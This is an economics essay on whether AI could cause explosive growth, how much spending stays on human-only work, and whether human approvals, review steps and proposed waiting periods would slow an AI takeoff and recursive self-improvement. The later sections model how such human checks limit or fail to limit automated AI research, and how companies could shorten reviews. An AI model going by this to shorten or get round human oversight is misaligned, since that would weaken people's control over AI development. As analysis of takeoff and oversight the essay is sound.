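Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considers whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The review gives three reasons why it might. AI workers could restore increasing returns to scale, in which doubling all inputs more than doubles output. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly. Finally, automating many tasks within a short period could cause a huge rise in output.

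That last reason is compatible with a ceiling because it involves a large rise in the level of output over a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu also assess nine objections, including production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible but don't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The main objection to Jones and Tonetti is about robots, which Bayesian Investor expects to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Another objection is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include much effect from general-purpose AI. On this view, energy and other physical resources will soon limit growth more than human labor does. Humans might still do dementia care and sports, but companies can build more factories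 without either.

The objection is strong against using past automation to predict when a robot will be able to rewire a house. It is weaker against a limit on the output people value, because building more factories doesn't produce more human company. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

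*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. If some tasks are permanently reserved for humans, automation must stop once only those tasks are left. But even temporary explosive growth could transform the world. At 30% a year, output would rise 190-fold in 20 years. With a 10% human-only share and full movement of workers, that increase is well below the ceiling of 1,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.67, but seven times the ceiling at 0.3.

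## Do people spend more on human work as machines make them richer?

Even a mild taste for human work can end up taking nearly all of people's money. In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows this with an imaginary economy in which people consume only machine-made goods and human work. Their satisfaction, which economists call utility, is

*utility* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of human work, and *e* is about 2.718. These people don't care much about human work. Machine-made goods can bring them up to 10 units of utility, while human work can add at most 1.

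Suppose *L* stays at 1 because the population doesn't grow, while machines make more and more goods. People divide their money so that the last dollar they spend on each thing brings the same satisfaction. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more unit. Marginal utility is 10*e*^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and *e*^(−*L*) for human work. Spending on each is its price times its quantity.

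| *K* | Price of a machine-made good (human work = 1) | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

When *K* doubles from 5 to 10, the price of machine-made goods falls by a factor of nearly 150. People get twice as many of these goods and spend about 1/74 as much on them.

At *K* = 10, human work accounts for 99% of people's spending but only 6% of their total utility. People spend this much on it, even though it is no more enjoyable than before, because they already have almost as many machine-made goods as they can enjoy, so one more is worth almost nothing to them.

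In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage. By the 1990s, the real price of artificial light had fallen by a factor of 40,000, according to Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* People didn't use 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

Trammell's result depends on the ceiling of 10 on what machines can offer. If the first part of the formula were 10 × ln(1 + *K*), which keeps rising, but ever more slowly, human work's share would start at 7% when *K* is 1 and fall toward 3.5%. In general, spending on machine-made goods shrinks relative to spending on human work if doubling their quantity cuts their price by more than half. Nobody can observe whether that will hold for people who own a thousand times as much as we do.

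### Richer buyers

The table shows what happens when machine-made goods become plentiful for everyone. Trammell's formula also makes human work a luxury, meaning a richer person spends a larger fraction of their budget on it even at the same prices.

At the prices for *K* = 5, with the average budget set to 1, someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human work because machine-made goods are still the better use of every dollar. Someone with the average budget spends 52% of it on human work, and someone with ten times that budget spends 81%. The share approaches about 83% for the extremely rich.

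Most growth models leave this effect out. They assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way, which makes the mathematics much easier but rules out luxuries. Trammell thinks this is part of the reason economists have underrated human work, although he still expects the labor share to fall toward zero.

### Imas's case

Imas expects AI to change the production of goods the way machines changed farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were farmers, and now fewer than 2% are. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas thinks that if AI makes most other things cheap, people will spend what they save in the relational sector.

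Household spending provides some evidence that people spend more on human work as they get richer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Rich households therefore spend a larger share of their budgets on these categories, which makes them luxuries.

Imas also points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and have people cook for them. These examples are suggestive, but complete records of billionaires' spending would be better evidence, because they would also include things like jets, which people don't buy for the human work in them.

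The historical evidence comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They wanted to know why workers move from farms to factories and then to services as countries develop. There are two main explanations:

- *Price effects.* Services become more expensive relative to food and manufactured goods, and can take a larger share of spending as a result. This is the Baumol effect.
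- *Income effects.* People get richer and would spend a larger share on services even if relative prices had never changed.

Comin and colleagues estimated the income and price effects from household surveys in the United States and India and from the postwar history of 39 countries. Imas cites the estimate in their 2019 draft that income effects account for over 75% of structural change. They lowered the figure to 73% in a 2020 draft and wrote only "the bulk" in the published abstract. All three are shares of the shift in employment that their model predicts within each country. Timo Boppart had earlier found that income and price effects mattered about equally, so the exact figure depends on the model.

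The shift toward services also doesn't seem to fade as countries get richer. Comin and colleagues split their data on rich countries at the median income and found no clear difference between the halves in how strongly spending shifted with income. This helps Imas's argument, because an effect that weakened at higher incomes would matter less in a much richer world.

But the study's main analysis divides the economy into only agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and trucking as well as nursing, and a customer who wants a parcel delivered may not care whether a person drives the truck. Rising incomes moved workers into services at a time when most services needed human workers. The study therefore shows that richer people want more services, but not whether they would still want humans to provide them if machines could.

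### A growing sector and a falling labor share

Imas accepts that the labor share may fall. He argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, which would keep the labor share well above zero.

The relational sector can grow while the labor share falls, because the economy's labor share is the average of each sector's labor share, weighted by the sector's size. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) applies this formula to public services, where automation lowers the labor share within a sector but a shift of spending toward labor-intensive services raises the average.

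Suppose relational work makes up 30% of the economy. Workers receive 70% of the income from it and 46% of the income from everything else, so the overall labor share is 53%. AI then takes over nearly all other work, and workers' share of the income from that work drops to 2%. The relational sector grows to half of the economy, but its own labor share falls to 60% because concert halls and hospitals buy more machines. The overall labor share is then 31%. Imas would be right about the relational sector, but workers' share of national income would still have fallen by about two fifths.

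In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) traced the purchases of American households back through the supply chain to see how much of the money ended up as pay. Richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, so decades of economic growth should have raised the labor share. Meanwhile, computers and other equipment were getting cheaper, and firms used more of them in place of workers.

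According to Hubmer's 2018 draft, equipment prices fell relative to consumer goods prices by about 3% a year before 1982 and 6% a year afterwards. The two forces roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, which would explain why the labor share was fairly stable for so long. After that, the effect of cheaper equipment became the stronger of the two.

Imas and Trammell both cite this study. Imas takes it to show that people can shift their spending toward labor-intensive work while the labor share falls. Trammell concludes from it that the effect of technology can outweigh the effect of people's tastes, and he sees no reason why AI would change that.

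I think Hubmer's findings fit Trammell's view slightly better, but they don't settle the argument, because "labor-intensive" doesn't mean "human-only". A plumber's visit is labor-intensive because no robot can do the job yet. If robots become able to do plumbing, rich households will still pay to have their pipes fixed, but none of that money would have to go to a person. Hubmer's data can't separate spending on work like this from spending on services that people specifically want a human to provide.

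### The exchange in the comments

Imas ends his essay with a response to Trammell, arguing that Trammell's question is about the distant limit, while his own is about where spending and jobs will go as AI makes goods cheap. Trammell replied in a comment that predicting the future labor share requires considering everything AI will change, including the invention of new products.

Trammell's main objection is that Imas treats two ways of getting richer as the same. A person can have more money to spend on existing products, or can live at a time when there are better products to buy. We can learn about the first by looking at billionaires. But someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends today. The medieval lord could hire musicians and servants, but couldn't buy a car or a phone.

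Trammell adds that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending.

Imas's possible answer is that machines first had to make basic goods affordable. When factories began to make shirts and chairs, most households were too poor to pay extra for a craftsman's version. He expects spending to swing back toward human work once basic goods are cheap enough.

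The claim that spending will swing toward human work as people get richer is plausible but hard to test, because it doesn't say how rich people must be before the swing begins. Many Americans can already afford all the plain shirts they could wear, and they have mostly spent the savings on things other than tailors. But human performers are a very narrow category. Spending on schools and hospitals has grown enormously, and Imas's broader category is the one that matters for most jobs.

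### New goods

Trammell illustrates the effect of new products with Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all the income, because Mongolians would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until they had more than enough, while a song would take as much work as ever. A thousand years later, people still devote almost none of their spending to songs, because people invented things that no number of horses could replace.

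He represents this by letting the ceiling on machine-made goods rise:

*utility* = *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)).

*N* is the most utility that machine-made goods could provide with the products invented so far. With *L* fixed at 1, human work's share of spending depends on whether *N* grows as fast as *K*.

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Ceiling (*N*) | Human work's share of spending |
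|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 89% |

In the second row, machines produce ten times as much of the same products, and people spend nearly everything on human work. In the third, inventors have also raised the ceiling tenfold, and people spend almost nothing on human work. The last row shows what happens if production then grows tenfold again without new inventions.

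Trammell expects invention to keep up for an extremely long time, since AI will be able to design new products as well as make them. He cites soft drinks as evidence. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of the US soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. The company could always limit supply to keep the price up, and many customers were loyal to the brand, but competitors kept introducing sodas that people liked about as much.

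The comparison with human work is imperfect, because a new soda can easily replace Coke by doing roughly the same thing, but a listener who came to hear a human musician won't accept a robot as a replacement. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on a close replacement, though, since the listener might skip the concert to do something that didn't exist before. He concedes that people may never pay less to watch humans play football than to watch machines, and that even a huge research effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching the best human players.

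Inventors can also create new kinds of human work. Basketball was invented in 1891, and podcasting did not exist as a job in 1990. In the formula, such inventions would raise the second part as well as the first. But each person's working hours are limited, while the supply of machines can keep growing, so new human services would have to become more and more valuable per hour to keep their share.

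Imas's earlier essay on growth supports Trammell here. To explain why people won't run out of things to buy, Imas lists past inventions such as air conditioning and video games, and suggests that AI could add personalized companions, virtual reality and longer lives. Most of these would give people a reason to spend money on machines.

### Wants that are hard to satisfy

Even without new products, some people may want unlimited amounts of what machines can already provide. Trammell's examples include extra years of life and, more unusually, philanthropy. A utilitarian who believes that machines can be happy might want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, because each additional mind would be worth as much to her as the last.

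Suppose she values a unit of machine production spent this way at 0.01 units of utility, compared with 10 for her own first unit of goods. Her tastes otherwise follow Trammell's first formula, and one unit of human work is available for each person like her.

At first, her budget looks like everyone else's, with human work taking 52% of it at *K* = 5 and about 84% at *K* = 7. Beyond that point, another machine-made good for herself is worth less to her than another happy mind, so she puts all further machine production into creating minds. The share of her budget spent on human work then drops to 27% at *K* = 100 and below 4% at *K* = 1,000.

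If many people were like her, the share of spending that goes to human work could rise for decades before collapsing. A rise in spending on human work over the next 20 years would therefore be good evidence for Imas's prediction about those years, but much weaker evidence about the long run.

Few people are utilitarians of this kind. But Trammell points out that once machines can build more machines without human help, even one such person could in principle grow so rich that everyone else's spending became negligible, as could someone who competes for status through investment.

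### The cost of time

Human services often take up the buyer's time as well as money. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on anything else, and Trammell argues that concertgoers will give up more by going as machines provide better ways to spend an evening.

His second formula is

*utility* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + *L*.

Here *L* is the fraction of a person's time spent with a human provider, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Time with a human is worth 1 and time with machines is worth *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)), so people spend no time with human providers once machine time is worth more than 1. If *N* is 2, for example, machine time is worth 0.79 when *K* is 0.5, and people choose humans. When *K* reaches 1, machine time is worth 1.26, and they switch entirely to machines. Because the formula doesn't include price, human performers couldn't win back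 their audience by working for free.

Trammell says that someone who prefers a Waymo to an Uber wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, just as few people would go back to horses if they were free too. He makes the same argument about other things people have in limited supply. A meal cooked by a human uses up appetite that could have gone to a better meal, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

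The sudden switch from all to nothing results from the simple formula, in which the tenth hour with a human is worth as much as the first. But people like variety. If *L* is the share of waking time spent with humans, and that time is instead worth the square root of *L*, the first hours matter most. The best choice is then *L* = 1/(4*Q*²), where *Q* is the value of machine time. A person with 112 waking hours a week would spend 28 hours with human providers if *Q* is 1, 7 hours if *Q* is 2, and 17 minutes if *Q* is 10. Demand for human work still falls sharply as *Q* rises, but it never reaches zero.

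The argument is strongest for entertainment. It is weaker for nursing, because a patient is in the hospital bed whether a person or a robot looks after her, and weaker still for a judge's signature, which takes up nobody's leisure. A nanny takes up the child's time rather than the parents'. People who no longer have jobs would also have perhaps 40 more hours a week to fill, so they should give up less by spending an evening at a concert.

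Imas accepts that time puts some limit on the demand for human services, but thinks this demand can keep growing over a very wide range of incomes.

### The labor share in 2026

The official US labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 53.7% a quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after World War II and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

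A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, was lower still at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The measures differ partly because economists disagree about how much of a self-employed person's income to count as pay.

These figures are very weak evidence about the demand for human-only work. Most of the fall in the labor share happened before businesses used much AI, and economists have also blamed foreign trade and the growing market power of large companies. A falling labor share is consistent with both Imas's and Trammell's views.

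The figures do help show how much spending would have to change to keep the labor share high. The middle estimate of the human-only share was 9% of wages, or about 5% of national income. If machines took over all other work and reserved work kept the same share of income, the labor share would fall to about 5%. Trammell thinks a labor share below 5% would concentrate wealth and influence almost as much as a share of zero. For workers to keep even half of their present share, reserved work's share of national income would have to be between five and six times what it is now.

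That rough estimate suggests that people would have to redirect about a fifth of all income toward work they want only from humans, and that a moderate taste for human company won't be enough.

### Who has the money?

Income effects depend on who gets richer. Imas's earlier essay on growth describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking. The machines could produce far more food, but nobody would buy it, because the owners already have as much as they can eat and the workers no longer have any money.

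In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. AI lowers prices by 30%, but it also cuts the labor share from 60% to 5%, so total output falls from 100 to 52. By the same formula, output would be 68 if the labor share fell only to 30%.

Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy, since owners could invest their savings or find new things to buy, and governments could give everyone a share of the income from machines. The later essay adds that owners who want human services would pay workers for them. For example, a musician paid by a billionaire can then buy fish. Whether this income reaches most workers depends on what owners want to buy, because people with no income can't add to the demand for human work.

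### Measured growth

A shift of spending toward human work would lower the growth rate of GDP, even if machines kept improving as fast as before. Government statisticians calculate growth roughly as an average of the growth rates of different sectors, weighted by how much people currently spend on each. If human work takes a fraction *w* of spending, then

growth = (1 − *w*) × growth of machine-made output + *w* × growth of human-only output.

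Suppose machine-made output grows 30% a year and human-only output doesn't grow. Measured growth is 27% if human work takes 10% of spending, but 3% if it takes 90%.

In Trammell's first example, the change could happen within a decade. The table assumes that *K* starts at 1 and grows 30% a year.

| Time | *K* | Human work's share of spending | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 9% | 27% |
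| After about 4 years | 3 | 20% | 24% |
| After about 6 years | 5 | 52% | 14% |
| After about 9 years | 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

This is how the ceiling that reserved work puts on output would appear in official statistics. If Trammell is right that new products will keep human work's share small, measured growth would instead stay close to 30%.

GDP includes investment as well as consumption, which makes the slowdown smaller. If 90% of consumer spending went to human work but half of GDP consisted of new machines and factories, human work would make up only 45% of GDP. Measured growth would then be 16.5%, assuming investment also grew 30% a year.

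Low measured growth would not necessarily mean that people were badly off. In the last row of the table, machine-made goods are about 1% of spending but provide 94% of people's utility. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth, and people who already have plenty of food and medicine would pay little for more, even though they would be desperate if the machines stopped.

The slowdown in that example correctly reflects how little further machine production adds to people's lives. Measured growth is more misleading when machines provide something new. If a $10 pill replaces $10,000 of nursing, patients are better off, but statisticians who count the pill and the nursing as separate products may record a fall in healthcare output. They would also miss most of the benefit if AI invented a cure for a previously untreatable disease, because there would be no earlier price to compare it with.

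Growth can also be high without doing people much good, for example when both sides in a lawsuit buy twice as much work from AI lawyers. GDP doesn't show who receives the income, either. Imas warns that losing wages could be terrible for a large part of the population even while the economy grows.

Someone who looked only at GDP could therefore misjudge how fast AI was advancing. GDP growth of 3% could mean that machine-made output was growing at 3% and human work was a negligible part of the economy, or that machine-made output was growing at 30% and people were spending most of their money on human work.

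## Does a human-only share slow an AI takeoff?

An entire AI takeoff could happen even if every concert pianist were still human. Work reserved for humans slows a takeoff mainly where AI developers or their suppliers can't go ahead without it, for example if a person has to approve each new model before anyone uses it.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model links the share of tasks that AI can do to the speed at which AI improves. Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

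The main quantity in the model is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run, Open Philanthropy's summary breaks it down as

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer gains as much as from doubling the number of chips.

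Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 calculations to train with the algorithms of 2020. AI able to do 20% of the tasks would take a ten-thousandth of that, or 10^32. He was very unsure about the gap and thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives arguments both ways about the size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The gap may be small, because human brains are only about three times as big as those of chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do even 20% of the tasks. But it could also be large, because machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the mental work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, and those machines were far from able to do the rest.

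Automation then speeds up further automation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate equations for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and the output of each feeds into the next period. When AI takes over tasks in software research, algorithms improve faster, and when it takes over tasks in hardware research, chips do too. When AI takes over tasks elsewhere, GDP grows and companies can spend more on training.

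In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if people do all the work and about 5 years if AI helps. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median crossing time was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### A curve that stops at 88%

Suppose that 12% of cognitive tasks are reserved for humans. The 12% is Friis and Riley's figure for the share of occupations that Americans oppose automating on principle. Davidson weights his tasks by wages, but the 12% isn't weighted that way, so it is only an illustration here.

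For simplicity, the table also assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 20% of tasks. It shows the percentage of all tasks that machines take over.

| Effective compute | Nothing reserved | 12% reserved, all of it the hardest work | 12% reserved, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 10^33 | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 10^34 | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| 10^35 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
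| 10^36 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 10^37 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

If 12% of tasks are reserved for humans, automation never gets from 20% to 100%, so by this measure the takeoff never ends. A forecaster can fix this by redefining 100% as all the tasks that aren't reserved.

The length of the repaired takeoff depends on which tasks people reserve. If they reserve the hardest ones, machines can do everything else with a quarter of the effective compute, and the takeoff ends sooner than Davidson calculated. But reserved work isn't especially hard. Judged by the result alone, listening to a confession is probably easier than sorting out a company's taxes. If reserved tasks are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, machines still need 10^36 calculations for the hardest remaining tasks, and the takeoff lasts about as long as before.

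So far, the human-only share has changed only how forecasters measure the takeoff. Reserved tasks would slow the takeoff only if they limited research, chip production, or the funding for both.

### Machines that build machines

In many growth models, a shortage of human work holds back everything at once. Economists usually combine everything an economy makes into a single quantity, output, which people divide between consumption and investment. In the Forethought essay, Trammell points out that in these models, building a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. So if a lack of pianists limits output, it also limits the number of robots.

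Suppose output starts at 100 a year and can't rise above 1,000 because some of the work needs people. If 20% of output goes into new machines, that adds at most 200 machines a year. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the stock can't grow past 2,000, because at that point the 200 new machines only replace the 200 that wear out.

Trammell prefers to give consumption and investment separate equations. In his simplest version, people's consumption is

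*C* = *u*((1 − *s*)*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the number of robots, *s* is the fraction of them that build other robots, *L* is human labor, and *u* stands for people's tastes. The growth of the robot stock depends only on robots. With the numbers used earlier for this model, 1,000 robots grow by 10% a year and become about 117,000 after 50 years.

The long fall in equipment prices relative to consumer prices is some evidence that the two sides of the economy can come apart.

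If human work moves to the other equation, a handful of officials could limit the economy far more than all its pianists do. Suppose officials must approve each new robot and can approve only 300 a year. The stock then can't grow past 3,000, because at that size 300 robots wear out every year.

In an AI takeoff, the robot side of the model would include power plants, chip factories and AI research. Better research would let each robot build more. If a robot could build two others a year instead of half a robot, the stock of robots would grow 70% a year instead of 10%.

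### Could AI companies run short of money?

Reserving work for humans in consumer goods and services could still slow a takeoff indirectly. If people spend their money on human company, AI firms might earn less and buy fewer chips.

Reserving some work for humans should do little to discourage AI investment during most of the takeoff. Davidson calculated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because roughly half of a $100 trillion economy goes to pay. If 12% of that work were reserved for humans, the gain would be $8.8 trillion. That is still over 70 times the roughly $120 billion that Davidson estimated was spent each year on AI software and hardware research. Companies spend far more on AI now than when Davidson made that estimate, but a 12% smaller gain would hardly persuade investors to give up.

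The delay would also be short. If training budgets were 12% smaller, effective compute would be too. Davidson expected effective compute to roughly triple each year, not counting help from AI. At that pace, developers would make up the shortfall in about six weeks.

Demand could matter more once machine-made goods are extremely plentiful. In Trammell's example, people tire of these goods, and prices eventually fall so fast that if everyone doubled their stock of robots, each owner could hire far less human work than before. An investor who wanted only human-performed concerts would therefore stop building robots.

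But some people want longer lives, stronger armies or the largest fortune, and they would have reason to keep building. In any case, the takeoff will probably be over before machines produce more goods than people can enjoy.

### Which human work is inside the loop?

People still do much of the work of building AI, but not necessarily because it is reserved for them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, humans drove every step of AI development for most of its history, and the company now delegates a growing share to AI. Its agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

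Most of the remaining work would not stay with humans if a machine could do it perfectly and for free. An AI company would let a machine choose its next experiment if the machine chose better, and nobody pays extra for a model that humans trained by hand. Preference and status therefore protect almost no work inside the loop. Rules made by governments or by the companies themselves could still reserve some of it, by requiring a person to approve a training run before it starts, issue a permit for a data center, or review a model's safety before anyone uses it.

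Permits affect only one part of effective compute, spending on chips. Suppose no new permits were issued and this spending stopped growing, but companies could still replace old chips with better ones. Davidson's sources suggested that software efficiency was doubling about once a year and computation per dollar every two and a half years. At those rates, effective compute would still grow 2.6-fold a year and cross his gap in nine and a half years. If AI then sped up software research until efficiency doubled every three months, crossing the gap would take three years.

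Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact. If AI is safe, he thought, the share of tasks it can do might rise from 20% to 100% in three years, while the share it is actually used for might take ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%. He expected workers to try to block their replacements and people to hesitate to hand over decisions such as running the government. But he thought automation of AI research, where rules would slow a takeoff most, would follow capability closely, because regulation would apply less strongly there and AI companies have strong reasons to use their best models for it.

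### A review that takes a tenth of the time

Even a small human step can limit how much AI speeds up development if nothing can shorten that step. Suppose a developer takes 200 days to produce a new model, including 20 days of human review. However much AI speeds up the other 180 days of work, a new model will still take at least 20 days.

| Speed-up of the other work | Length of a cycle | Overall speed-up |
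|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 110 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 38 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 22 days | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 20 days | 10 times |

In general, if review takes a fraction *f* of the original cycle and AI makes the rest *x* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*x*).

If work reserved for humans takes up a share *f* of a project's original time and gets no faster, automating the rest can't speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/*f*, which is 10 when *f* is 10%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

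The human review adds little delay at first. When the other work goes twice as fast, the cycle takes 110 days, compared with 100 if review sped up too. The delay matters much more once AI could otherwise do the whole job in two days, but even then a developer could produce about 17 models a year, which few people would call slow.

A fixed review limits progress more tightly than a reserved share of research tasks would, because extra machine work can partly make up for scarce human work but can't shorten a 20-day review. Under the ceiling formula with *r* = −0.5, if people kept 12% of research tasks, the combined research effort could still grow 69-fold, even if displaced researchers stayed idle.

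But few reviews have a fixed length. A company could hire more reviewers, have AI draft their reports, or start the review while the model is still in training. If half of the review ran alongside other work, the limit would rise from 10 times to 20 times. A rule that sets a minimum number of days after training is harder to get around.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

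The estimate could be far off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which suggests human approval isn't holding Anthropic back much now. But outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

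A doubling of progress implies that AI helps researchers far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
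2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the amount of work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace might therefore take about ten times as much work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure. Cotra compares such a gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

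These numbers give a rough upper limit on the human-only share inside the loop. By Amdahl's law, if people really work 12 times as fast, the steps that AI can't speed up must previously have taken less than a twelfth of their time. This is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and researchers may have dropped some steps.

The share could also be larger, if AI deserves less of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up should also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power reduces AI's part in the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

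labor^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45.

By this formula, tripling the computing power for experiments makes progress 1.6 times as fast with no help from AI.

Davidson's dates now look too late. In 2023, his median year for AI that could do every cognitive task was 2043. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Waiting 60 to 90 days

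Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal limit on this kind of acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei argued that developers should slow down enough for work on safety to keep up, although progress "will still seem fast". The sequel came out on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation:

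- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors
- pacing the frontier of AI

The speed limit would be a waiting period during which developers couldn't use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period on its own and may lengthen it.

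The table shows how many times a year one generation of AI could help build the next.

| Waiting period | If all other work took no time | If other work took 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The recommended wait therefore allows at most about four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, however good AI becomes, but it doesn't limit how much a model can improve in each round. If every generation had ten times the effective compute of the last, six rounds a year would increase it a millionfold. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during a takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 60-day wait would thus rule out a takeoff lasting a few weeks, but it might hardly affect one lasting three years.

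A waiting period also leaves more work to machines than a reserved task does, because older models can continue doing research while the newest one waits. Suppose the wait is 60 days and the new model would make research 20% faster. The older models do work in that time that the new model would have finished in 50 days, so the company loses 10 days. If the new model would have tripled the speed of research, the company loses 40 days. The same wait therefore causes a short delay when models improve gradually and a longer one when they improve in leaps, which is when people have most reason to want extra time.

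Anthropic has also tried a longer delay, putting off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It moved staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is good evidence that a company can make use of extra weeks, but it doesn't show whether the next model will be safer.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). How such an agreement would affect a takeoff depends on what control means. Requiring people to understand and approve every training run would reserve work for them in each generation of AI, while requiring only that they can switch a system off would reserve almost none until something goes wrong.

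### Would such rules work?

Some critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. Häggström wants the driver to stop, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would total 360 to 540. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. That may be a good reason not to stop, but it doesn't justify choosing 14 days over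 60.

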